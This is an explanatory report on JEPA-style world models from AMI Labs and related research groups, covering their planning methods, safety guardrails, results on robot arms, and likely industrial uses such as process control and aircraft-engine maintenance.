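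Replanning less often saves computing time but leaves errors uncorrected for longer. LeWorldModel, for example, carries out all five actions of a plan before it makes a new one. *Stuck in Place* (2026) describes a planner that scores the whole imagined path, with 51% of the weight on the last state and only about 3% on the state that the next action will reach. Such a planner can favour plans that do little at first and a lot later, and if it replans at every step, it can replace each plan before reaching the later actions.

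Distant goals are hard to reach because prediction errors build up over a long plan. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) tested LeWorldModel on simulated parking, where it reached goals about a metre away in at least 96.9% of trials but goals four metres away in at most 20.8%. LeCun proposes planning at several levels, with each level setting the goal for the one below. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, a high-level model would plan to reach the airport, a lower one to find a taxi, and one below that to walk down to the street. LeWorldModel doesn't do this, and Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons among its limitations.

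### When a low cost is misleading

Replanning corrects errors in the system's position, but it doesn't help if lowering the cost moves the system away from the goal. The planner measures distance between representations, and the prediction loss doesn't require that distance to match physical distance. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a task where the two agreed only at short range. Beyond about 120 units, moving away from the goal could lower the cost. A separate network could recover the correct position from the representation almost perfectly, but the planner's formula didn't use that information.

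Searching harder can also produce a worse plan. If the toy model had one bad spot, where it predicted that an action of −1 moves the state forward by 0.9, the plan (−1, 1) would get a perfect score but actually end at 0. Someone who tried four sensible plans would probably never encounter this error, but a search through thousands of plans, with each round concentrating on the lowest costs so far, is quite likely to find it.

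The same thing happens with real models. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, the search's final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved, even though the final plan's predicted result was better. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) concludes that a low predicted error is not enough evidence that a plan will work. Buyers therefore need suppliers to report results measured on the machine, because the planner's predicted error can make a plan look better than it is.

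### Can safety limits be part of the plan?

AMI Labs says on its website that its systems will plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". In LeCun's slides, a task cost applies to the predicted final state, and the guardrails are costs that apply to the predicted states along the way. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that systems should be controllable and safe "by design not by fine-tuning". He says developers use fine-tuning to make LLMs safe.

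This design lets the system reject a dangerous plan before anything moves, and it lets an engineer tighten the limit in the toy example from 0.8 to 0.7 without retraining the model. Fine-tuning makes bad outputs less likely but gives the operator no separate limit to inspect or adjust.

But the system checks the limit against a predicted state, so the check is only as reliable as the prediction. In the toy example, the plan (0.8, 1) passed because the model predicted a state of 0.72 after step one. If the true factor is 0.8, the state reaches only 0.64 and the error is harmless. If the true factor is 1.1, the state reaches 0.88 and breaks the limit, even though the plan passed the check. Replanning comes too late to prevent this, because the system detects the breach only after it happens.

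The system can break a guardrail that is a penalty rather than a strict limit. Suppose that exceeding 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.1 to a plan's distance from the goal. The plan (1, 1) then scores 0.1, lower than the safe plan's 0.18, so the system chooses it and exceeds 0.8. A larger penalty would fix this case, but someone has to know in advance how large it must be.

The toy state was one number with a clear meaning, but none of LeWorldModel's 192 numbers is labelled "angle" or "distance to the wall". An engineer who wants to limit a physical quantity must train another network to read it out, and that network makes its own errors. Maes and colleagues could recover an object's position accurately, but they had trouble recovering a cube's orientation with each of the three models they compared, so a limit on how far a part may tilt would be hard to enforce with such a model.

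Kim and colleagues, who include researchers at Toyota's North American research arm, tested all this on simulated parking, with 96 trials in each of three settings. They counted a trial as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, if it was a truck with a trailer, jackknifed. They first added a network to LeWorldModel that predicted the distance to the nearest obstacle, and heavily penalized plans that seemed to come too close. Depending on the setting, 12.5% to 41.7% of trials were still unsafe.

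The researchers' own method, JEPA-Shield, had no unsafe trials among the 288. It converts the predicted representations into physical positions and headings and adds a margin for error. To set the margin, the researchers compared predictions with actual outcomes in 1,000 recorded runs and made it wide enough to cover the error in about 95% of them. The system accepts an action only if the vehicle would stay safe anywhere within the margin and could still come to a safe stop afterwards. If no new action passes, the system uses the last stopping plan that passed.

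In the toy example, if tests suggest that the true factor could be as high as 1.1, the system should add a margin by checking the limit with 1.1. The plan (0.8, 1) then fails the check, and the system chooses (0.5, 1), which is less accurate and should end 0.45 short of the goal. In the parking trials, where an unsafe trial counted as a failure, margins raised the success rate with the trailer from 72.9% to 82.3%.

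These results support a weaker claim than AMI's. Safety limits fit naturally into planning, but most of the protection came from physical measurements, error margins and a stopping plan that Kim and colleagues added around the JEPA. No violations in 288 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would be far too high for a machine that parks a hundred times a day. The obstacles also stood still, and the mathematical guarantee holds only if the system has located the obstacles correctly and new situations resemble the recorded ones. A worn bearing or a new supplier's steel could end that resemblance without anyone noticing.

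*Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which also builds on LeWorldModel, takes a similar approach and carries the model's estimated errors through the planning. AMI hasn't said whether its own guardrails will include margins for such errors. An industrial buyer should ask whether they will, and how AMI would recalibrate the margins as the equipment ages.

### Pixels or representations?

LeCun argues against predicting pixels partly because he spent ten years "essentially failing" with that approach, as he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, an interview published by an AMI investor. One of his examples is a pen balanced on a hand, which will certainly fall when the hand lets go, but in an unpredictable direction.

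A model trained to predict pixels with a squared loss would blur the falling pen. Suppose a pixel will be black (0) if the pen falls left and white (1) if it falls right, with equal chances. A model that predicts 1 is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5. A model that predicts grey (0.5) is always off by 0.5, so its average squared error is only 0.25. Training therefore favours grey, even though the pixel will never be grey. A JEPA can avoid this by leaving the direction out of the representation and keeping only the fact that the pen falls.

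LeCun therefore says in his slides that world models should not be video generators, world simulators or even digital twins (software replicas of particular machines, kept up to date with sensor data).

The argument is strongest when the unpredictable detail doesn't matter. If a robot has to catch the pen, the direction of the fall matters a great deal, and an encoder that drops it removes information the robot needs. If the encoder keeps the direction, the averaging problem returns. LeWorldModel's predictor gives a single answer, so with a squared loss it will tend towards the average of the two falls. This average is a list of numbers rather than a blurred image, but the plan may still aim at a place where the pen never lands.

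Generative models can handle uncertainty by sampling one possible future at a time. A diffusion model, the type behind many image and video generators, can show the pen falling left in one clip and right in the next. A planner could in principle generate several clips and prepare for both outcomes. The robot company 1X already uses video prediction for control. According to Gamble, one model predicts what should happen next and a second turns that prediction into movements. But generating full video for thousands of candidate plans would take a great deal of computation, which gives LeCun's approach a clear practical advantage.

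*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a more careful reply. It agrees with LeCun that exact pixels should not be the final aim, but argues that reconstructing the picture is a good way to find out what a representation has lost. The Fraunhofer experiment supports this argument. Redrawing the scene from that model's representation would have shown at once that the disc and the objects were missing.

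JEPA developers can use the check without changing how they train. Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn LeWorldModel's finished representations back into pictures, purely for inspection. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the pictures kept the general layout but lost details such as the gripper's angle. Knowing this would be useful to someone who needs the gripper at the right angle.

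The Shanghai laboratory says that only testing can show how much reconstruction matters, and that seems right. The most informative test would be to train both kinds of model on the same recordings with the same amount of computing, then compare how often their plans work on the same machine. LeWorldModel's best-known speed result, that it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, doesn't compare the two kinds because DINO-WM also predicts representations.

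## How well do JEPA systems control real robots?

JEPA systems can guide a robot arm to pick up and move small objects, even in rooms that don't appear in their training data, but in published tests they fail far too often for a production line. In a test from November 2026 with six varied tasks, the best system succeeded in 64 of 120 attempts. This research comes from Meta and several universities, not AMI, although LeCun and his AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat worked on the earliest of these systems while at Meta.

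### Meta's first tests on robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues built their system in two stages. They first trained V-JEPA 2, an encoder with about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the networks to predict the representation of the missing parts. This can teach a model how things usually move, but not what a robot's commands do. They therefore froze the encoder and trained a new action-conditioned predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot recordings.

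This second stage used less than 62 hours of video from DROID, a public collection of recordings of people steering a Franka robot arm by remote control. A factory could record that much on one robot in eight working days. Nobody had to label the recordings, which included both failed and successful attempts. If other machines need as little data, AMI could adapt a general model to a new customer fairly cheaply.

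Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, and collected no training data there. Each robot had one ordinary camera. They compared the system with Octo, a vision-language-action model trained on over a million robot recordings. They trained Octo further on DROID and gave it the same goal pictures. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

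| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp. This may be partly because the researchers supplied three pictures for the longer task, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The system worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four, so a person had already done the long-range planning. Chance may also have played a part, since 16 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%.

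The same researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a generative world model from Nvidia that predicts video. They trained Cosmos further on DROID and used the same search method to plan with it. On one graphics chip, Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds, although it considered ten times as many candidates. At 18 movements per attempt, picking up and placing an object would take about 72 minutes of planning with Cosmos and just under five with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos never completed that task, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

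This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that planning with representations takes less computation than planning with video. It is weaker evidence that the representations make better plans, because Cosmos had fewer candidate plans to choose from. Meta's researchers were also adapting Nvidia's model to a new job, and they knew of no earlier attempt to do so. Nvidia has since released Cosmos 3.

V-JEPA 2-AC was sensitive to camera position. It has to infer from the image which way the arm will move in response to a command, and the robot's base is often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one reaching test, the correct movement was 10 cm to one side, but the model's best-scoring movement was about 5 cm in that direction. Replanning can correct this kind of error. An error in direction would be more serious, and could occur if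 a forklift bumped the camera stand.

### Do bigger models control robots better?

Meta continued this research after LeCun left. In October 2026 Zholus and colleagues released RoboJEPA, a family of predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers combined 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and humanoids. The collection has 6,692 hours of recorded action, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC's. About 41% of those hours come from one project, AgiBot World, so the data is less varied than the number of datasets suggests.

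The main result is a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as developers spend more computing on its training:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, L is the average difference between predicted and actual representations over nine steps, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing. The researchers chose the constants A, α and γ to fit measurements from models with up to 2 billion parameters, then checked the formula against models with 4 and 8 billion. On recordings of a real robot, the formula's predictions were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.002 for the simpler formula that researchers commonly use for language models.

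With the constants for the real robot, the formula gives an error of roughly 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations, 0.26 at 10²¹, 0.23 at 10²² and 0.22 at 10²³. Each tenfold increase in computing reduces the error by less than the one before, and the error can never fall below E, which is 0.218. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to the limit of what they can learn from this dataset, and that further progress will probably need more varied robot data. This supports AMI's plan to get data from industrial partners.

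But the limit also depends on the training method. The first RoboJEPA models were trained to predict only two steps from their own output. On a simulated task where the arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance, larger models often did worse than smaller ones, despite having lower prediction errors. The researchers then repeated the last training phase with ten-step predictions and sharper images. This lowered the estimated limit, and larger models now did better on the task. So a lower prediction error does not guarantee better control when a model has to plan further ahead than it was trained to predict.

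In the simulated kitchens, different tasks needed different amounts of computing. Moving the empty arm to a position took about 10²⁰ operations, and doing so with an object in the gripper took about three times as many. Reaching around the appliance began to work at around 10²¹. No model could push a bag of flour towards a target until about 10²², a level that only the models with at least 2 billion parameters reached. This last test counted any movement of the bag towards the target as a success, so it shows that the larger models could predict that pushing moves a bag, but not that they could put the bag where someone wants it.

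The choice of encoder mattered too. Zholus and colleagues began with V-JEPA 2, but their predictors often collapsed beyond a certain size. Training became stable when they switched to its successor, V-JEPA 2.1. The two encoders are about equally good at recognising actions in video, but V-JEPA 2.1 is far better at locating things. It scores 47.9 out of 100 for outlining objects, against 24.4 for V-JEPA 2, and its error in estimating distances is less than half as large. But it does worse on a test of intuitive physics, scoring 58.8% against 66.0%.

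The researchers suspect that precise spatial detail matters more for robot control than the physical understanding these tests measure. They have not tested this directly, and the encoders also differ in size and training data. If they are right, an encoder for robots should keep a lot of detail about where things are. LeCun's design allows this, but his argument for leaving out detail would be less useful as a guide to building such an encoder.

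### RoboJEPA on a real arm

Zholus and colleagues also tested every size of RoboJEPA on three tasks, using a Franka arm with two cameras. The system received only one picture, showing the finished result, so it had to plan the whole task itself. They compared it with π0-FAST and π0.5, two vision-language-action models associated with the company Physical Intelligence. Those two models received written instructions. None of the models had extra training on the tasks.

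| Model | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Larger models were clearly better at grasping and lifting. The researchers saw that small models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while large ones could recover after a bad first attempt. For pick-and-place the pattern is less clear, and the model with 2 billion parameters scored slightly higher than the one with 8 billion. That difference means little. The researchers report 30 trials per task, which gives a result of 27% a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. (The number of trials may have varied, since a rate of 2% is impossible with 30.)

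The comparison with π0.5 is hard to interpret. π0.5 succeeded at pick-and-place in 53% of trials but never completed the lifting task, even though it must have lifted objects to place them. Zholus and colleagues suggest that the word "lift" is rare in DROID, the dataset used for the π models' final training. If so, π0.5 failed because it didn't connect the instruction with the movement, which more examples might fix. RoboJEPA avoided this problem because it received a picture of the goal. A picture also contains information that an instruction such as "lift the cup" leaves out, including exactly where the cup should end up.

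On these figures, a buyer who mainly wants to move objects from one place to another would choose π0.5. RoboJEPA's advantage is that its performance varied less between tasks. Both conclusions are tentative because the systems differed in how they were trained, controlled the arm and received their goals.

### Longer tasks and practice on the robot

Many factory jobs consist of stages that a robot must complete in the right order. LeCun proposes planning at several levels, but the upper level can easily choose an intermediate goal that the lower level can't reach. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to fix this. The researchers are at LeCun's university in New York, but he did not co-write the paper.

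The RS-JEPA method keeps V-JEPA 2-AC as the lower level and adds an upper level that predicts where the lower-level planner will end up if it aims for a given intermediate goal. An ordinary upper-level world model instead predicts what the scene could look like later. The only way to find out where the planner will end up is to let the robot try, so the system learns from its own attempts, including failed ones.

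This helps, for example, in a task where the robot has to open a drawer blocked by a cup. A picture of the open drawer looks fairly similar to the current scene, so a planner that compares representations makes the arm pull, and the drawer hits the cup. After practice, RS-JEPA's upper level can predict that pulling will leave the drawer stuck. It then searches for an intermediate goal from which the lower level can succeed, such as a scene with the cup moved aside.

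He and colleagues tested this on a B601-RS robot arm, using two cameras and pictures of the goal. They first trained the shared world model on 180 remote-controlled demonstrations. Every method then had the same 360 practice attempts on the robot. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials of each task. It includes Metro-WM, the strongest rival method, which takes its intermediate goals from pictures of earlier attempts.

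| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Metro-WM | RS-JEPA before practice | RS-JEPA after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 13 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Open a blocked drawer | 3 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Take a cube out of a closed drawer | 1 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Clear a table | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Put rings on a peg in order | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Insert a peg after a change to the robot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Total out of 120 | 24 | 43 | 26 | 64 |

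Practice raised RS-JEPA's total from 26 successes to 64, but V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded only 24 times even after using its own 360 attempts to update its world model. Metro-WM's 43 is the fairest comparison for RS-JEPA's 64, because Metro-WM is a good alternative that had the same experience. All the methods did about equally well at stacking cups, which needs little planning ahead.

The peg task most closely resembles a problem factories have. The researchers halved the distance the arm could move in one step, then allowed two rounds of practice. RS-JEPA adapted much better than the others, with 11 successes against 3 for Metro-WM. Real machines also change as they wear or after repairs, though usually more gradually and in ways nobody knows in advance.

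Practice takes time and may damage equipment. If an attempt takes three minutes, including putting everything back, 360 attempts take 18 hours. A manufacturer could easily spare that time for a robot that will do the same job for years, provided that failed attempts break nothing. Dropping a cup is harmless, but a company wouldn't let a robot learn by ramming the door of a half-finished car. The robot could practice in a simulator instead, but the simulator would have to predict contact and friction well enough for the training to carry over to the real task.

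In simulation, RS-JEPA needed far more practice, with a budget of about 10,000 attempts for each group of tasks. On the group with the longest tasks, it succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Metro-WM and 11.6% for V-JEPA 2-AC. It took 0.12 seconds per decision, compared with 1.59 for V-JEPA 2-AC. It is faster because its lower level is given a nearby goal and needs a much smaller search to find a way to reach it.

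Results from one laboratory may not carry over to another. HWM, an earlier planner with several levels, raised success at pick-and-place on a Franka arm from 0% to 70%. In tests by He and colleagues, it completed 30 of 120 attempts (25%), compared with 24 for V-JEPA 2-AC. The tasks and the robot were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but RS-JEPA's figures could also drop when another laboratory tests it.

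### Skipping the search

Searching through thousands of plans is slow, but a network that proposes good actions directly can reduce or replace the search. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a small JEPA both to predict the next representation and to propose actions that resemble those in its training data. The researchers work at four universities in the United States, Switzerland and Canada, and one of them, Randall Balestriero, also helped develop LeWorldModel.

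In simulation, LeWAM started its search from the proposed actions instead of random ones and reached its goal in 93.5% of trials across ten environments, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with its usual search. LeWAM also produced 52.5 plans per second, compared with 1.6 for LeWorldModel. When the goals were 100 steps away, LeWAM's success rate on four of the tasks fell to 46.2%, still above LeWorldModel's 10.9%.

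The researchers turned planning off for the tests on a physical robot. After training on demonstrations of each task, LeWAM received no goal picture and carried out the actions its network proposed. It completed 30 of 90 trials: 16 of 30 at picking up and placing a T-shaped block, 8 of 30 at pushing the block into position and 6 of 30 at stacking rolls of tape. π0.5 completed 26 of 90 after training on the same demonstrations. Diffusion Policy, an established method for imitating demonstrations, completed 35, but none of the tape-stacking trials.

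With 90 trials each, these totals are too close to rank the three methods. LeWAM needed about 13 times less computation than π0.5 for each group of actions, which could matter to a company running the model on a cheap chip inside the robot. But Diffusion Policy needed no more computation than LeWAM, so the difference doesn't show an advantage specific to JEPA. The experiment also didn't test whether planning with a world model works on real hardware, because LeWAM did no planning in it.

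### From a laboratory table to a production line

A production line needs a much higher success rate than any of these systems has reached on a task with objects. Suppose a robot handles one part a minute for an eight-hour shift, or 480 parts. At a success rate of 99%, someone would have to step in about five times. At the 80% that V-JEPA 2-AC achieved with a cup and three goal pictures, it would be 96 times, and at RoboJEPA's 27% for pick-and-place, about 350. Jobs with several stages are harder, because a robot that completes each of ten stages 99% of the time finishes the whole job only about 90% of the time.

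The trials are also too few to show the reliability a factory would want. To show with reasonable confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a supplier would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Simulations can provide that many attempts (Zholus and colleagues ran more than 50,000 trials, mostly in simulation), but they can miss the wear, dirt and odd lighting that cause failures in a real plant.

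Speed has improved more than reliability, though the tests used different computers. RoboJEPA's largest model takes several seconds to make each plan, even on a cluster of graphics chips. Its first plan in a trial involves about 300,000 predictions, and it makes a new plan after every two movements. If each plan takes five seconds, a full trial of 20 movements includes 50 seconds of planning. The arm finishes each movement before the system looks at the scene again, so it would struggle to follow a part on a moving conveyor. By comparison, π0.5 sent commands to the same arm 15 times a second.

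Precision is another obstacle. V-JEPA 2-AC brought the gripper to within 4 cm of its target, which is close enough to approach a cup but not to fit a bearing. RoboJEPA's planner kept the gripper at a fixed angle to make the search easier, so it couldn't turn a screw or tilt a part into a slot. To rotate the gripper, the planner would have to choose three more numbers at every step.

A manufacturer that makes the same part thousands of times can at least use a photo of a finished one as the robot's goal, though the photo has to be taken from the same position as the robot's camera. Making goal pictures also takes work. For RoboJEPA, researchers moved the arm through a set motion and placed the object in its grip by hand.

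Written instructions may soon be a practical alternative to pictures. In the longest simulated tasks, RS-JEPA succeeded 50.7% of the time with instructions and 51.9% with pictures. This is much more encouraging than Strohm and colleagues' results with sentences. But the network that interprets the instructions learned from the final frames of demonstrations, so the result is little evidence of how well the system would do jobs that nobody has demonstrated.

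The systems that handled the longest tasks needed local training. RS-JEPA needed demonstrations and practice on its own robot, and LeWAM needed demonstrations of each task. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA ran in new places without demonstrations from the robots they controlled. An industrial customer would probably accept local training, because it knows in advance which machine and which job it wants to automate.

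The first suitable jobs are likely to be ones where the robot can check its result and try again with little delay or harm, such as sorting returned goods into bins. RoboJEPA's best model grasped an object in 67% of trials. Three independent attempts would succeed at least once 96% of the time, but the real rate would be lower because an object that is slippery or awkwardly shaped stays that way on every attempt. A supplier could measure the real rate in an afternoon with a few hundred objects from the customer's warehouse.

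## What could a factory or an engine maker gain over the software it has?

A factory or an engine maker would gain most from a learned model where its own equations are slow, incomplete or out of date. It would gain little where a simple controller already holds a temperature or pressure steady, which is most of what control software does in a typical plant. There is little evidence from industry so far, because nearly all tests of JEPA use video, simulated tasks or robot arms. The two tests closest to AMI's market used sensor data from a water-treatment testbed and a four-cell 5G network, and JEPA did slightly better than other learned models in both.

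### What industry already uses

Most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. A PID controller measures the error, e, between a target and a sensor reading, and calculates a correction, u:

u = Kₚ·e + Kᵢ·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt

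Suppose a furnace should be at 1,450 degrees and the sensor reads 1,440. The first term adds fuel in proportion to the ten-degree shortfall. The second adds more if the furnace has been too cold for a while, and the third reduces the fuel if the temperature is already rising quickly. An engineer only has to choose the three constants, and the controller runs on cheap hardware that any plant technician understands.

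The theory behind PID assumes that doubling the correction doubles the effect. According to the same paper, PID controllers perform poorly on strongly nonlinear processes that never settle, and when their constants are badly chosen. A basic PID loop reacts only to its own error, so neighbouring loops can work against each other.

Model predictive control can coordinate several settings at once and keep temperatures and pressures within limits. It plans the same way as a JEPA system, but its model predicts physical quantities. Engineers often build that model by disturbing the plant on purpose and recording the response, and they have to repeat some of this work when the plant changes.

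The process industries already plan with models, and LeCun himself calls world models "an old idea in optimal control" in his slides, citing a procedure from 1962. AMI would change where the models come from. Engineers now write them down or fit them for a chosen set of variables, whereas AMI wants to learn them from all the data a plant records, including video and vibration.

Physics simulations use equations to calculate how air, heat or metal will behave. They can deal with designs nobody has built, but they need specialists and sometimes days of computing. A digital twin can build on such a simulation. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) defines the term strictly, excluding monitoring software because it cannot control the machine and typically has no central model of it, and feedback controllers because they act on the machine without modelling its state.

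| Tool | What it needs | What it does well | Main upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | A sensor, a valve or motor, three constants | Holds one value steady at low cost | Retuning |
| Model predictive control | A model of how settings affect the process | Coordinates settings within limits | Refitting the model after changes |
| Physics simulation | Equations, geometry, material data | Predicts untried designs and conditions | Specialists and computing time |
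| Digital twin | A model and live sensor data | Tracks one particular machine | Keeping the model in step with the machine |
| Learned world model | Records of varied actions and their results | Could capture effects the equations miss | Checking for drift and retraining |

A learned model can need considerable upkeep. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system from Liveline, an American company. For each product, the system trains several candidate networks to predict the output of the manufacturing process. It then trains several more to recommend settings, using the chosen predictor as a simulator. It looks for drift every week, and if a new predictor fails its checks twice, the plant goes back to PID control.

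Liveline trains its recommending networks by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in the simulator. In his slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model predictive control, and to use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result. His approach would remove Liveline's second round of training, but the plant would have to search for a plan every time it needed a decision. That search is a small burden for a kiln that needs new settings every ten minutes.

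### LeCun's aircraft engine

When LeCun gave WIRED the example of an aircraft engine, he also mentioned lower emissions as a goal, but he didn't say which actions the model would compare. SiliconANGLE took him to mean designing components. But in his interview with Gamble, he listed a turbojet engine among the things a world model could control, and control means choosing settings while the engine runs. Design and control need different data and carry very different risks.

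For design, the actions are choices such as the shape of a blade or the position of its cooling holes. The data come from the maker's past simulations and test rigs, and the goal could be lower fuel use at a given thrust. In a conversation with Manyika in *Daedalus*, LeCun calls the kind of model this needs phenomenological, meaning that it predicts what a system will do without explaining why. In fluid dynamics, for instance, an engineer sometimes needs only lift and drag, and a trained network can predict these at a coarse scale much faster than a detailed simulation can. The engineer can then search for the design that gives the desired result (LeCun and Manyika).

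If one detailed simulation takes ten hours, an engine maker needs 10,000 hours to test 1,000 blade shapes. A network that takes a second per shape could rank all 1,000 in about 17 minutes, and the maker could then simulate the best 20 in detail in 200 hours. A wrong prediction would waste computing time but wouldn't endanger anyone, because the maker would still simulate and test the blade before it flew. Engineers already use fast approximations of this kind, though, so AMI would have to show that its networks are more accurate or need fewer simulations to train.

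Choosing running settings is harder. The pilot asks for a certain thrust, and the engine's computer sets the fuel flow, the angle of adjustable vanes and the valves that release air from the compressor. Its sensors measure shaft speeds, temperatures, pressures and vibration. A planner would look for the settings with the lowest total cost:

cost = fuel + a × emissions + b × wear

It would also have to deliver the requested thrust, keep the turbine below its temperature limit and prevent the airflow in the compressor from reversing.

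The weights a and b matter because the goals conflict. Hotter combustion tends to save fuel, but it produces more nitrogen oxides and wears out the turbine sooner. Suppose an engine burns $10 million of fuel between overhauls, and each overhaul costs $5 million. A setting that cuts fuel use by 0.5% saves $50,000, but if it also brings the overhaul forward by 2%, it adds about $100,000 in overhaul costs, and the airline loses money. A model that predicted fuel use perfectly but wear badly would recommend the wrong setting.

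Maintenance may be the most promising use. Here the actions are washing the compressor, inspecting a part or taking the engine off the wing, and an engineer has days to check the recommendation. The maker's physics model describes a healthy engine well, but every engine in service has its own history of dust, salt and repairs. A learned model could supply the difference:

prediction = physics model + learned correction

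If the physics model predicts an exhaust temperature of 600 degrees and one engine keeps running at 612, the learned part adds 12 degrees and can learn how that correction changes with altitude and thrust. The maker can also cap the correction at, say, 30 degrees, to limit the harm a bad one would do. A model learned entirely from data has no physics prediction to fall back on.

### Where a learned engine model could fail

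Engines produce plenty of data but few examples of faults. LeCun's slides mention more than 1,000 sensors on a modern turbofan and 25,000 on an Airbus A380, measured thousands of times a second. At 5,000 readings a second from each sensor, the A380 would produce 4.5 trillion readings on a ten-hour flight, almost all of them from healthy parts. If a fault occurs once in a million flight hours and a fleet flies two million hours a year, the maker gets about two examples of it a year.

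A JEPA could also discard the early signs of such a fault. Strohm and colleagues' encoder left out small moving objects because they hardly affected the prediction loss, and a slight rise in the reading of one vibration sensor out of 1,000 would affect the loss just as little. An engine maker could reduce this risk by giving more weight to sensors its engineers know are important, but that brings back some of the manual work AMI hopes to avoid.

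Wear is also hard to track because a model may mistake a harmless change in operating conditions for a change in the engine's health (*Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling*, 2026). For example, a take-off on a hot day and a worn turbine both raise the exhaust temperature.

Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, trained a network to predict how many more cycles (roughly, flights) an engine would last, using four datasets from NASA's C-MAPSS benchmark. The typical error was 16.2 cycles with one operating condition and one type of fault. A second type of fault raised it only to 16.8, while six operating conditions raised it to 19.3, and both together raised it to 20.0.

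Even these figures give little evidence of what a network could add to an engine maker's own software, because the C-MAPSS data come from a thermodynamic simulation of a commercial turbofan, as *Hybrid quantum recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prediction* (2025) explains. A network that does well on them has partly learned to reproduce a physics model that NASA already had. The benchmark also has only 21 sensors per engine, and the readings from seven of them never change, according to *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025).

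AMI would have to beat simpler networks as well. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) reports an error of 13.3 cycles on the easiest C-MAPSS data from an LSTM, a type of network from the 1990s. The paper also offers a what-if simulator, which resembles an action-conditioned model and lets a commander estimate how much combat stress would shorten an engine's life. These estimates can't be checked against the paper's data, which come from a simulated commercial engine and include no combat.

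LeCun has a partial remedy for this kind of operation outside the recorded range. He told Manyika that future systems should predict how reliable their predictions are. When a prediction is uncertain, the system should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, as infants do when they drop toys from a high chair. An engine maker can do this on a test rig but not during a commercial flight.

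Industrial engineers usually prefer to stay close to what has worked. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) proposes a "safety corridor" around settings that succeeded in similar past conditions. The corridor widens or narrows with the model's confidence. This protects the plant but limits the gain, since the largest savings may lie at settings nobody has tried.

### Early warnings in a water plant

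The most relevant JEPA test on factory-type sensor data is about warnings rather than control. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SC-JEPA*, trained a model to predict whether the next 100 sensor readings would contain an anomaly. They used five public datasets, one of which comes from a water-treatment testbed that researchers attacked on purpose. (The others come from spacecraft and computer servers.)

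On the water data, 98% of SC-JEPA's warnings were correct, but it missed 42% of the windows it should have flagged. By the test's definition, a warning also counts if the anomaly has already started, which makes the task easier than true early warning. The researchers combine both kinds of error into a score called F1, on which 100 is perfect:

| Model | F1 on the water data |
|---|---|
| SC-JEPA | 72.9 |
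| TS-JEPA, an earlier JEPA | 72.0 |
| PatchTST, a general time-series network | 70.6 |
| LSTM-VAE, an older reconstruction method | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model | 17.3 |

The language model's low score fits LeCun's view that LLMs are the wrong tool for sensor data, but the model had three billion parameters, so its score is little evidence of how the best LLMs would do. PatchTST is a better comparison for a factory, and it scored within about two points of SC-JEPA.

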